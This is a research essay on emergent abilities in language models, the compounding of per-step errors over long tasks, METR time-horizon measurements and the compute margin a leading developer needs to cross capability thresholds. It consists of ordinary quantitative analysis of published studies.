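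Wei's other main argument was that a smooth measure would be very valuable if developers could use it to forecast the strict score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Developers had not been able to tell from small models' falling error on the BIG-Bench tasks when scores would start to rise. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but Wei wrote that other abilities were unpredictable even from models with half the compute.

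He also gave counterexamples. When models converted words from the phonetic alphabet into ordinary spelling, their prediction error itself fell abruptly at a certain model size. Some partial-credit scores also rose sharply at the same point as the strict ones.

Wei accepted that progress might look continuous if researchers tested enough model sizes, since nobody expects a model with 1,000,001 parameters to do far better than one with 1,000,000. He thought this mattered little, because researchers still couldn't predict the rise from the flat part of the graph before it. For two competing developers, however, the steepness of the rise matters as much as its predictability, because a small lead gives little advantage when the rise is gradual, even if the ability was a surprise.

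### Thresholds that remain under smoother scoring

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. They used the same mix of English and Chinese text but varied the amount used to train each model. They compared the models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the training text, rather than by size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or large and trained on less.

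On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of math word problems in English and in Chinese. On these, models stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and the threshold was almost the same for the exams and the math problems.

The researchers then rescored the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score improved before that point, but this didn't require any knowledge of the subject, so it doesn't support Schaeffer and colleagues. On a four-option question, a model that gives every option 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that picks an option at random and gives it 70%, with 10% for each of the others, averages 1.02. It can improve from 1.02 to 0.75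 just by becoming less confident. No model scored better than 0.75 until its loss fell below about 2.2.

This is good evidence that some thresholds don't come from the scoring. But Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve after which scores climbed gradually, so a model that had just passed the bend would do only slightly better than guessing. The value of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and their way of dividing it into tokens.

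### Forecasting an ability before it appears

If developers can forecast a threshold, a small lead is less likely to surprise anyone. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast thresholds using only models that still failed at the task. Finetuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. They found that finetuned models began to succeed at an earlier stage of development than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and that this happened earlier still with more finetuning data.

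The researchers measured how the starting point *E*, expressed as a level of pretraining loss, moved with the number of finetuning examples *D*. They fitted the formula

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *C*

where *k*, *a* and *C* are constants estimated from the data. By reducing *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, they could estimate when a model would start to succeed without finetuning.

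They fitted the formula to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training, and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. They correctly predicted the start of improvement on MMLU using models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. The gap in compute was 3.9 times for math word problems, 2.3 for judging whether sentences were grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions. On MMLU and the common-sense questions, they too found that the threshold remained when they used a continuous measure.

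Wei had asked for evidence that researchers could predict emergent abilities from weaker models, and these results provide some. The range is short but similar to the compute margins between the leading American developers. A developer with half its rival's compute could sometimes use its own models to work out that the rival was about to gain an ability, or already had it. It might also gain that ability sooner by finetuning. The method has had little testing on harder tasks, though. Snell and colleagues forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, but the largest had only 70 billion, so they couldn't check the forecast.

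Other work suggests that forecasting from small models requires a lot of care. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. The researchers also tried to predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters from models with 4 to 34 million. A model's developer must choose its training settings, such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

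Small models were much more sensitive to these settings. About 8% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Lourie and colleagues measured loss rather than particular abilities, but their result suggests that poor settings can also create a false jump. If researchers choose settings that hurt their small models but that a larger model tolerates, the larger model will look like a sudden advance.

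### When luck decides which model has an ability

A number called the seed determines the random starting values of a model's parameters and often the order of its training data. Researchers usually train just one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of many sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, although only their random seeds differed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose fairly gradually. But a researcher who trained only one model of each size might have seen a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the seeds.

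The split remained when the researchers scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so strict scoring did not cause it. No model below a certain size succeeded. For addition, the first successes appeared abruptly when the network reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Most models succeeded only at larger sizes, so the size at which a typical model's performance jumps can overstate the smallest size that can learn the task.

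Fully training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the final parts with random values and retrained them on a mixture of news text and exam questions. They did this 80 times for each setup. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group failed even to answer in the required format, while the other did at least as well as guessing. All 80 models with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as guessing.

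If chance affects whether a training run produces an ability, a modest compute lead would improve the odds of getting that ability without guaranteeing it. Suppose a follower's run has a 40% chance of producing the ability and the leader's larger run has a 60% chance. If the runs are independent, the leader alone gets the ability 36% of the time, and the follower alone gets it 16% of the time. In the remaining 48% of cases, they both have it or both lack it.

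Nobody has shown that frontier models vary this much. The addition models were tiny, and the Qwen models had relearned a skill after the researchers damaged them. But the experiments show that testing one model at each size is not enough to locate a threshold.

### What might change inside a model

Krakauer and colleagues object to treating abruptness as the mark of emergence. They explain that in the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when a system organizes itself in a way that allows a new and simpler description. Scientists can describe a fluid by its pressure and flow, for example, without tracking every molecule. To show emergence by this standard, researchers need to find a new internal method of solving problems, not just a steep graph. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists some candidates, including internal representations that models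 use to keep track of arithmetic.

Induction heads are one of the clearest examples of a real sudden ability. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that look back at earlier text. Suppose a document mentions "Dr Okafor" and later repeats the word "Dr". One head records which token came before each token, so "Okafor" carries the information that it followed "Dr". A head in a later layer uses this information to find "Okafor" and make it more likely to come next. Neither head is much use for this without the other, so the ability can appear quickly once both are in place. But very small models can learn it, so this threshold is far below the scale of the models that developers compete over today.

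Some tasks also need a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that transformers, the standard type of language model, can solve only with enough layers. The paper presents this as strong evidence that emergence is not a mirage. The result shows that a real threshold can exist, but the problem is artificial. A practical task might have several solutions that need different numbers of layers, and a model that writes out intermediate steps may not need to do all the work in one pass through its layers.

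Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a more general explanation of how smooth progress and sudden abilities can coexist. They suggest that a network's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) breaks their theory into three assumptions:

1. Networks reduce their prediction error by learning discrete skills.
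2. They learn the most useful skills first.
3. The frequency with which each skill is needed falls as a power law, so a few skills are needed constantly and a great many only rarely.

Suppose the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α + 1), where α is positive. If a model has learned the *n* most common skills, its remaining error comes from the others, whose frequencies add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α. If *n* grows in proportion to the size of the model, the error follows a smooth scaling law, even though the model either has each skill or lacks it.

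With α equal to 1, a model that has learned 100 skills lacks the one it needs about 0.6% of the time, and a model with 200 skills lacks it about 0.3% of the time. Learning the 101st skill lowers this rate by only 0.006 percentage points, too little to see on a graph of average error. But a task that depends on that skill goes from impossible to possible. If a task needs several skills, the model can't do it until it has learned all of them. A skill can also be rare in the training data but extremely valuable.

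Michaud and colleagues confirmed the theory's prediction on simple artificial datasets, but for real language models they found only tentative evidence that the frequencies follow the required pattern. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power-law distribution of subtasks but suggests that networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. If so, the individual jumps would be much less sharp. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls during training.

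*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on why small models miss rare skills. It first examines simple networks that learned 32 tasks at once. Each task consisted of features, and a feature's usefulness was its importance within the task multiplied by how often the task appeared. A network with room for *N* features kept the *N* most useful ones. Small networks began to learn a rare task whenever they encountered it, but further training on common tasks erased what they had learned. Larger networks had enough room to retain it until the next example arrived.

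The researchers then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with examples of two invented tasks inserted. One task was to compare tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was a form of arithmetic. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. Models also learned the comparison task less well when the researchers kept the total number of examples the same but inserted them in widely separated batches.

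These results suggest that a follower could use better data to compensate for having less compute. Huang and colleagues note that adding more examples of a task may teach it more efficiently than building a larger model. A follower could try this if it knows which ability it lacks, but it would be harder for an ability that nobody expected.

Researchers have also looked for sudden changes during the training of a single model. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare and tracked the words it produced. They report that it went from writing fragments to coherent words at a distinct point in training, although its loss curve showed nothing unusual. One tiny model is weak evidence, and a sudden change during training doesn't necessarily mean that ability will jump between finished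 models of different sizes.

### What is settled and how to test the rest

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a steep rise in a score doesn't prove that a model changed suddenly. Their explanation accounts for much of the early evidence, including the arithmetic results. Wei was also right that a jump can matter even if it disappears under a smoother score. If users need the whole answer to be correct, a model that goes from getting 14% of answers right to 61% has become far more useful to them, even if its chance of getting each token right rose gradually.

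Scoring doesn't explain every sudden new ability, however. Du et al., Snell et al. and Zhao et al. all found thresholds or splits under continuous measures. We don't yet know whether the abilities that matter most in competition between developers, such as doing AI research, appear abruptly in frontier models, because most of the evidence comes from exam questions, arithmetic and small models.

In a better experiment, researchers would train many models with different seeds at each of a series of closely spaced compute levels, perhaps 1.2 times apart, over at least a tenfold range. They would choose the training settings separately for each model size, use enough test questions to detect very low scores, and record both strict and continuous scores. The explanations predict different results for this experiment.

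| Explanation | Continuous score as compute grows | Models that differ only in seed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring alone | Rises steadily | Get similar scores |
| A minimum size for learning the task | Stays flat, then starts to rise | All fail below the minimum |
| Luck in training | Average rises steadily | Split into successes and failures, with successes becoming more common |

More than one explanation could be true of the same task, as Zhao and colleagues found for addition. University researchers could afford to run this experiment on small models, since the smallest in Lourie and colleagues' range take less than an hour to train on a single chip. It would be far too expensive at the frontier, but developers there could use finetuned smaller models to predict what their next model will be able to do, and publish the predictions before they train it. If those predictions were usually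 right for difficult, practical tasks, a rival with slightly less compute would have a reasonable chance of anticipating a threshold.

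## How small gains per step make long tasks reliable

Small gains at each step of a long task can compound into a large gain in reliability, much as they do under exact-match scoring. The size of this gain depends on how often models make mistakes, whether they detect those mistakes, and whether there are steps they cannot do at all.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of success then has the same form as an exact-match score:

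success = *p*^*n*

To find the longest task that the model completes with probability *s*, set *p*^*n* equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

longest task = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

When *p* is close to 1, the longest task a model can complete 50% of the time has roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step as its number of steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length.

| Per-step accuracy | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps | Longest task at 50% | Longest task at 80% |
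|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0% | 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps | 44 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps | 223 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99.9%, a gain of less than 5 percentage points, takes it from almost always failing a 100-step task to usually succeeding.

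The error rate has fallen fiftyfold, though the change looks smaller in percentage points. To go from completing 10% of long tasks to completing 90%, a model must cut its error rate per step by a factor of about 22, since ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) is about 22. This is true whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

Compounding alone therefore gives a slightly better model only a moderate advantage. If the follower's model is 99% accurate per step and the leader's model makes 20% fewer errors, the follower's model completes 37% of 100-step tasks and the leader's completes 45%. If the leader's model makes half as many errors as the follower's, it completes 61%.

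### An experiment with a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long models could keep up a very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The model had the plan and all the information it needed, so it could fail only by carrying out the plan badly.

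The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones with nearly the same first-step scores, so a test of single steps would not have shown most of the difference.

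By the formula, a model with a 50% chance of lasting 15 turns is about 95.5% accurate per turn, well below the best model's score on the first step. Its accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of earlier turns with one that contained a chosen share of wrong answers. Models with over 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record was all correct. Models made more mistakes as the share of errors in the record rose, and larger models were no less affected.

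The researchers suggest that models do this because they learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't have the problem. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

Another test measured the largest number of words a model could process in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, two very large models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, managed no more than six. The table shows the results for four leading reasoning models of 2025, with the per-step accuracy the formula gives for each length.

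| Model | Steps at 80% success | Per-step accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet by being about 0.04 percentage points more accurate per step. These accuracies are rough, since a model can add numbers in groups instead of one at a time. GPT-5 handled 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute in 2025. Differences in training methods and release dates probably explain more of that gap than compute does.

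### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures performance on more realistic work. It pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the model reaches that success rate only on easier tasks. Both horizons refer to the time people need for a task, and the model itself usually takes much less.

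The earliest figures below come from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), and the GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025). The 2026 figures come from METR's Frontier Risk Report, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarizes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
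| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Best public models, February–March 2026 | About 12 hours | About 1.5 hours | 8 |
| Developers' internal models, February–March 2026 | 16 hours or more | 3 to 4 hours | At least 4 |

The 2026 figures are very uncertain. METR's range for the best public models is 5 to 61 hours at 50% success, and it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because it had few tasks that long. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 literally. METR also reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

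The rate of improvement is better established than the horizons themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every analysis.

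A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A small lead in ability could produce a large difference in time horizon in the first range, but the best models passed that range long ago.

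*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents an updated, harder version of METR's test that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Whether the risk of failure is constant

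Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's first results. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. Survival analysts call the chance of failing in the next moment the hazard. With a constant hazard, a model has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does. If its 50% horizon is *T*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

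success = 0.5^(*t* / *T*)

Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. An AI system with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This statistical model is the chain formula with very short steps. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

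The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that, at between a quarter and an eighth of the 50% horizon. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant hazard. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve:

success = e^(−(*t* / *c*)^*k*)

Here *c* sets how long a task the model can handle, and *k* determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

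At high reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while a *k* of 0.6 gives about 40 seconds. METR fits a different curve, which matches the data about equally well but gives 99% horizons around 20 times longer than the curve with *k*. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

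A falling curve of this kind can come from a mix of easier and harder tasks, even if models don't become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks and 25% on 16-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the one-hour result with a single constant hazard would give only 0.6% at 16 hours. The hazard seems to fall only because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

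*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a constant or rising hazard, then uses repeated runs to test for one. With a constant hazard, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at a task twice as long. This holds for easy and hard tasks alike, so it also holds for their average. If the hazard falls during a task, requiring two successes should lower the success rate at least as much as doubling the task's length does.

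In METR's data the loss was usually smaller. Zhao found no clear case of a falling hazard in any model, and he found evidence against it for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, results for nine of the ten strongest models also pointed against a falling hazard in the main analysis, but none did when he used only tasks that people had been timed completing. The results also depend on separate runs being independent, and they could instead be explained by difficulty for AI growing faster than the time people need. It is therefore still unclear whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant within a task. To settle this, researchers would need to run models on the same task at several lengths.

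### What the gap between 50% and 80% means

An 80% horizon of 1.5 hours means that a model's success rate averages about 80% across tasks of that length, but models are dependable on some of these tasks and almost always fail on others. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

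Other evidence also suggests that a large part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from differences between tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that repeated runs of a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. He also cites an estimate that requiring four successes in four runs shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 or 2.4. With a constant hazard and independent runs, the factor would be 4.

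This affects how much a lead matters. Suppose a follower is seven months behind, the average lag of Chinese models, and horizons double every 4.2 months. The leader's horizon is then about 3.2 times as long as the follower's. On tasks where the leader succeeds 80% of the time, the follower would succeed about 49% of the time with a constant hazard, or 64% with a *k* of 0.6. With a lag of two months, those figures would be 73% and 76%. The follower's average success rates are only moderately lower than the leader's, but much of the gap could come from tasks that the leader's model nearly always completes and the follower's almost never does.

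Reliability also varies on tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions on tasks such as counting objects in a picture and following simple rules, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Compounding alone would produce a drop of about this size, since four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right are all right 89% of the time.

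The differences between models were much larger by this standard. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored at least 98.5% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, their scores ranged from 19% to 92%. The twelve included small, fast models, so not all were close rivals. Still, the results show that models can score about the same at their best and differ widely in reliability.

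### Checking and repeated attempts

The chain formula applies when every mistake is fatal, but a programmer who sees a test fail can fix the code. Learning to notice errors can help a model as much as learning to avoid them. A model that is 99% accurate per step and corrects half its mistakes in time performs as if it were 99.5% accurate, which raises its success rate on 100 steps from 37% to 61%. If it corrects nine mistakes in ten, its success rate rises to 90%.

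Repeated attempts can help too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q* and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 37% chance of success, five attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A follower could then match a more reliable model by using five times as much compute on each task, provided that an automatic test, or another check that takes little compute, can pick out the attempt that worked. Without such a check, extra attempts help much less. Sinha and colleagues found that taking the most common answer from several attempts only slightly increased the number of steps that models could complete. Asking models to check their own answers didn't fully stop them from repeating earlier mistakes.

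Correlated failures limit the benefit further. Roughly as METR described for GPT-5, a model might always succeed on a third of tasks, never succeed on another third, and have a 50% chance on the rest. It would then succeed half the time overall. If it had a 50% chance on every task, five independent attempts at each would raise its success rate to 97%. With this split, they would raise it to only 66%, because more attempts don't help with the tasks it can't do.

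### One step that a model can't do

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer published a model of production in which a single bad step can destroy the value of all the others. He named it after the O-ring, a type of rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Leaving out capital, his formula is

output = *B* × *n* × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of steps, each *q* is the quality of one step on a scale from 0 to 1, and *B* is the output per step if every step is done perfectly. The chain formula is the special case in which every step has the same quality and the output is either a success or a failure.

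Because the reliabilities of the steps multiply, improving one step helps more when the others are reliable. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model does nine of them with 99% reliability but the tenth with only 5%. It completes the job 4.6% of the time. Making the other nine steps perfect would increase this only to 5%, while improving the tenth to 95% would increase it to 87%. If the other nine were only 60% reliable, the same improvement in the tenth would raise the completion rate from 0.05% to about 1%.

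A small lead can therefore have a large effect when both sides are good at almost everything a job requires but only the leader can do the last step. The multi-step cyber tests of 2026 involve chains of this kind. This route to a sudden change requires a large improvement in one ability, not a 22-fold drop in the error rate at every step, so the question is again whether individual abilities arrive abruptly.

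Models may lack the judgment that research work requires. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of general capability.

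If a follower's AI can do only nine of a job's ten steps, the follower can often give the remaining step to a person. It will then be slower than a leader that has automated all ten. How much slower depends on how long the person takes and how many people the follower has who can do that step.

### When delegation starts to pay

Reliability also determines whether using AI is cheaper than paying a person. *agent economics a botec on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on Ord's half-life, compares the two costs as tasks get longer. A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, while the AI's cost per success rises exponentially because the AI fails more times before each success on longer tasks.

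Suppose one AI attempt costs a fiftieth of what a person charges for the same task. AI is then cheaper for tasks of up to log₂(50), or about 5.6, half-lives. Halving the cost of AI raises this limit by only one half-life, or 18%, while doubling the half-life doubles it. The limit is less sharp if success falls more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard implies.

Human checking adds a fixed cost. In another made-up example, a company pays a contractor $1,000 for a job with 100 steps. An AI attempt costs $20 and an expert charges $300 to check it. If the attempt has failed, the company pays the contractor after all. With a success rate of *q*, the average cost is

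$320 + $1,000 × (1 − *q*)

This is less than $1,000 only if *q* is above 32%, which takes a per-step accuracy of about 98.9%. The company could also skip the check and accept the result as it is. If an unnoticed failure costs $5,000, the average cost becomes

$20 + $5,000 × (1 − *q*)

Skipping the check is the cheaper choice once *q* is above 92.5%, or about 99.92% per step.

| Per-step accuracy | Job success | AI with checking | AI without checking | Cheapest choice |
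|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 22% | $1,099 | $3,917 | Contractor, $1,000 |
| 99% | 37% | $954 | $3,190 | AI with checking |
| 99.5% | 61% | $714 | $1,991 | AI with checking |
| 99.9% | 90% | $415 | $496 | AI with checking |
| 99.99% | 99% | $330 | $70 | AI without checking |

The company goes from giving AI none of these jobs at 98.5% to giving it all of them at 99%, yet it saves only $46 on each. Dropping the check can matter much more, because the company can then use AI for as many jobs as its compute allows. If each expert checks two jobs a day, a company with 50 experts can use AI for only 100 jobs a day, however much compute it has.

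Suppose the follower's model is 99.91% accurate per step and the leader's is 99.93%, so the leader makes about 22% fewer errors. The follower still needs its experts and pays $406 per job, while the leader pays $358 without them. The leader's cost per job is only 12% lower, but it can run thousands of jobs a day while the follower runs 100. However, the leader must first check a large number of jobs to confirm that its success rate is above 92.5%.

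## How much extra compute it takes to cross a threshold

Halving a model's error rate per step makes it far more useful on long tasks, but a leader with twice the compute of its rivals won't necessarily have a model with half their error rate. The value of a compute lead depends on how steeply the success rate rises with compute, which researchers have measured for a few kinds of task.

We say that only one side is across a threshold if the leader succeeds at least 80% of the time and the follower at most 20%. The crossing width is the factor by which compute must grow to raise a model's success rate from 20% to 80%. If both sides use similar methods, the leader needs at least that many times the follower's compute. The cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, and stricter ones would give larger widths.

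### Two formulas for the crossing width

One formula uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, and 20% means odds of 1/4, so a model must multiply its odds by 16 to cross. Researchers often describe test scores with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the odds grow as a power of compute:

odds of success ∝ compute^*b*

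crossing width = 16^(1/*b*)

If the odds rise in proportion to compute, *b* is 1 and the crossing width is 16. If *b* is 2, the width is 4, and if *b* is 4, the width is 2.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a logistic curve that starts at the score a model would get by chance. With four options, that score is 25%, so scores of 40% and 85% are equivalent to 20% and 80% on a curve that starts at zero.

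Suppose the leader's margin multiplies its odds by *k*. The gap between the two sides is largest on a task where they are equally far from 50%:

largest gap = (√*k* − 1) / (√*k* + 1)

Even a margin that multiplies the odds by 10 gives at most 76% against 24%, which doesn't quite meet the definition.

The other formula is for tasks in which every step must go right. Suppose the error rate per step falls as compute to the power −*a*. If errors are rare, the chain formula for *n* steps becomes

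success ≈ e^(−*n* × error rate)

The exponent must shrink from 1.61 to 0.22 for success to rise from 20% to 80%, so the error rate must fall by a factor of 7.2:

crossing width ≈ 7.2^(1/*a*)

| *a* | Effect of doubling compute on the error rate | Crossing width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 29% | 52 |
| 1 | Falls by half | 7.2 |
| 3 | Falls by seven eighths | 1.9 |

This formula doesn't include the number of steps. If *a* is 1, a task ten times as long needs ten times as much compute at both the start and the end of the crossing, so the ratio stays at 7.2. Longer tasks therefore have higher thresholds, but those thresholds are no easier for a leader to cross alone.

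It is hard to tell from data which formula is right. The second also gives an S-shaped curve, a Gompertz curve, which is steepest at a success rate of 37% rather than 50%. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study of how AI agents' scores rise as they spend longer learning from an environment, reports that several S-curves fit almost equally well and gives theoretical reasons for preferring the logistic curve.

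*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It found that an S-curve and a straight line both fit the rise in a Qwen3 model's scores with the logarithm of compute. A researcher who has seen only part of a curve may therefore be unable to tell whether a steep section lies ahead.

More compute also doesn't guarantee that a model will ever cross the threshold. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits S-curves with a ceiling, which is the score that training approaches as compute grows. A follower whose training method has a ceiling of 70% needs a better method to reach 80%.

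### Measured slopes with the same methods

The cleanest measurements come from models that differ in compute but share a training recipe. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on a mixture of web text, code and math. They found that accuracy on twelve tests followed

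−ln(accuracy) = *A* / compute^*a*

where *A* and *a* are different for each test. This has the same form as the formula for long tasks, so the same crossing widths apply. When they fitted it to their smaller models, it predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute to within about 2 percentage points on average.

The labels in the paper's coefficient table don't match this formula, so the slopes below are a reconstruction that reproduces its accuracy figures. For grade-school math problems, *a* is about 0.37, which gives a crossing width of 200. A separate fit in the same paper, based on model size and amount of data, implies a value between 0.33 and 0.41. For short programming problems, *a* is about 0.18 and the crossing width is about 80,000. For a set of factual questions, *a* is 0.13 and the width is in the millions.

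The largest of these figures extrapolate far beyond the data. Even for the math problems, the formula implies that 80% accuracy would take nearly eight times the compute of the largest model in the study. But the largest figures agree with the slow gains on GPQA Diamond, which were 12 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 60-point rise would take a 100,000-fold increase.

Other tests may not follow such regular curves. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which reported the earlier figure that only 39% of tasks scale reliably, also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

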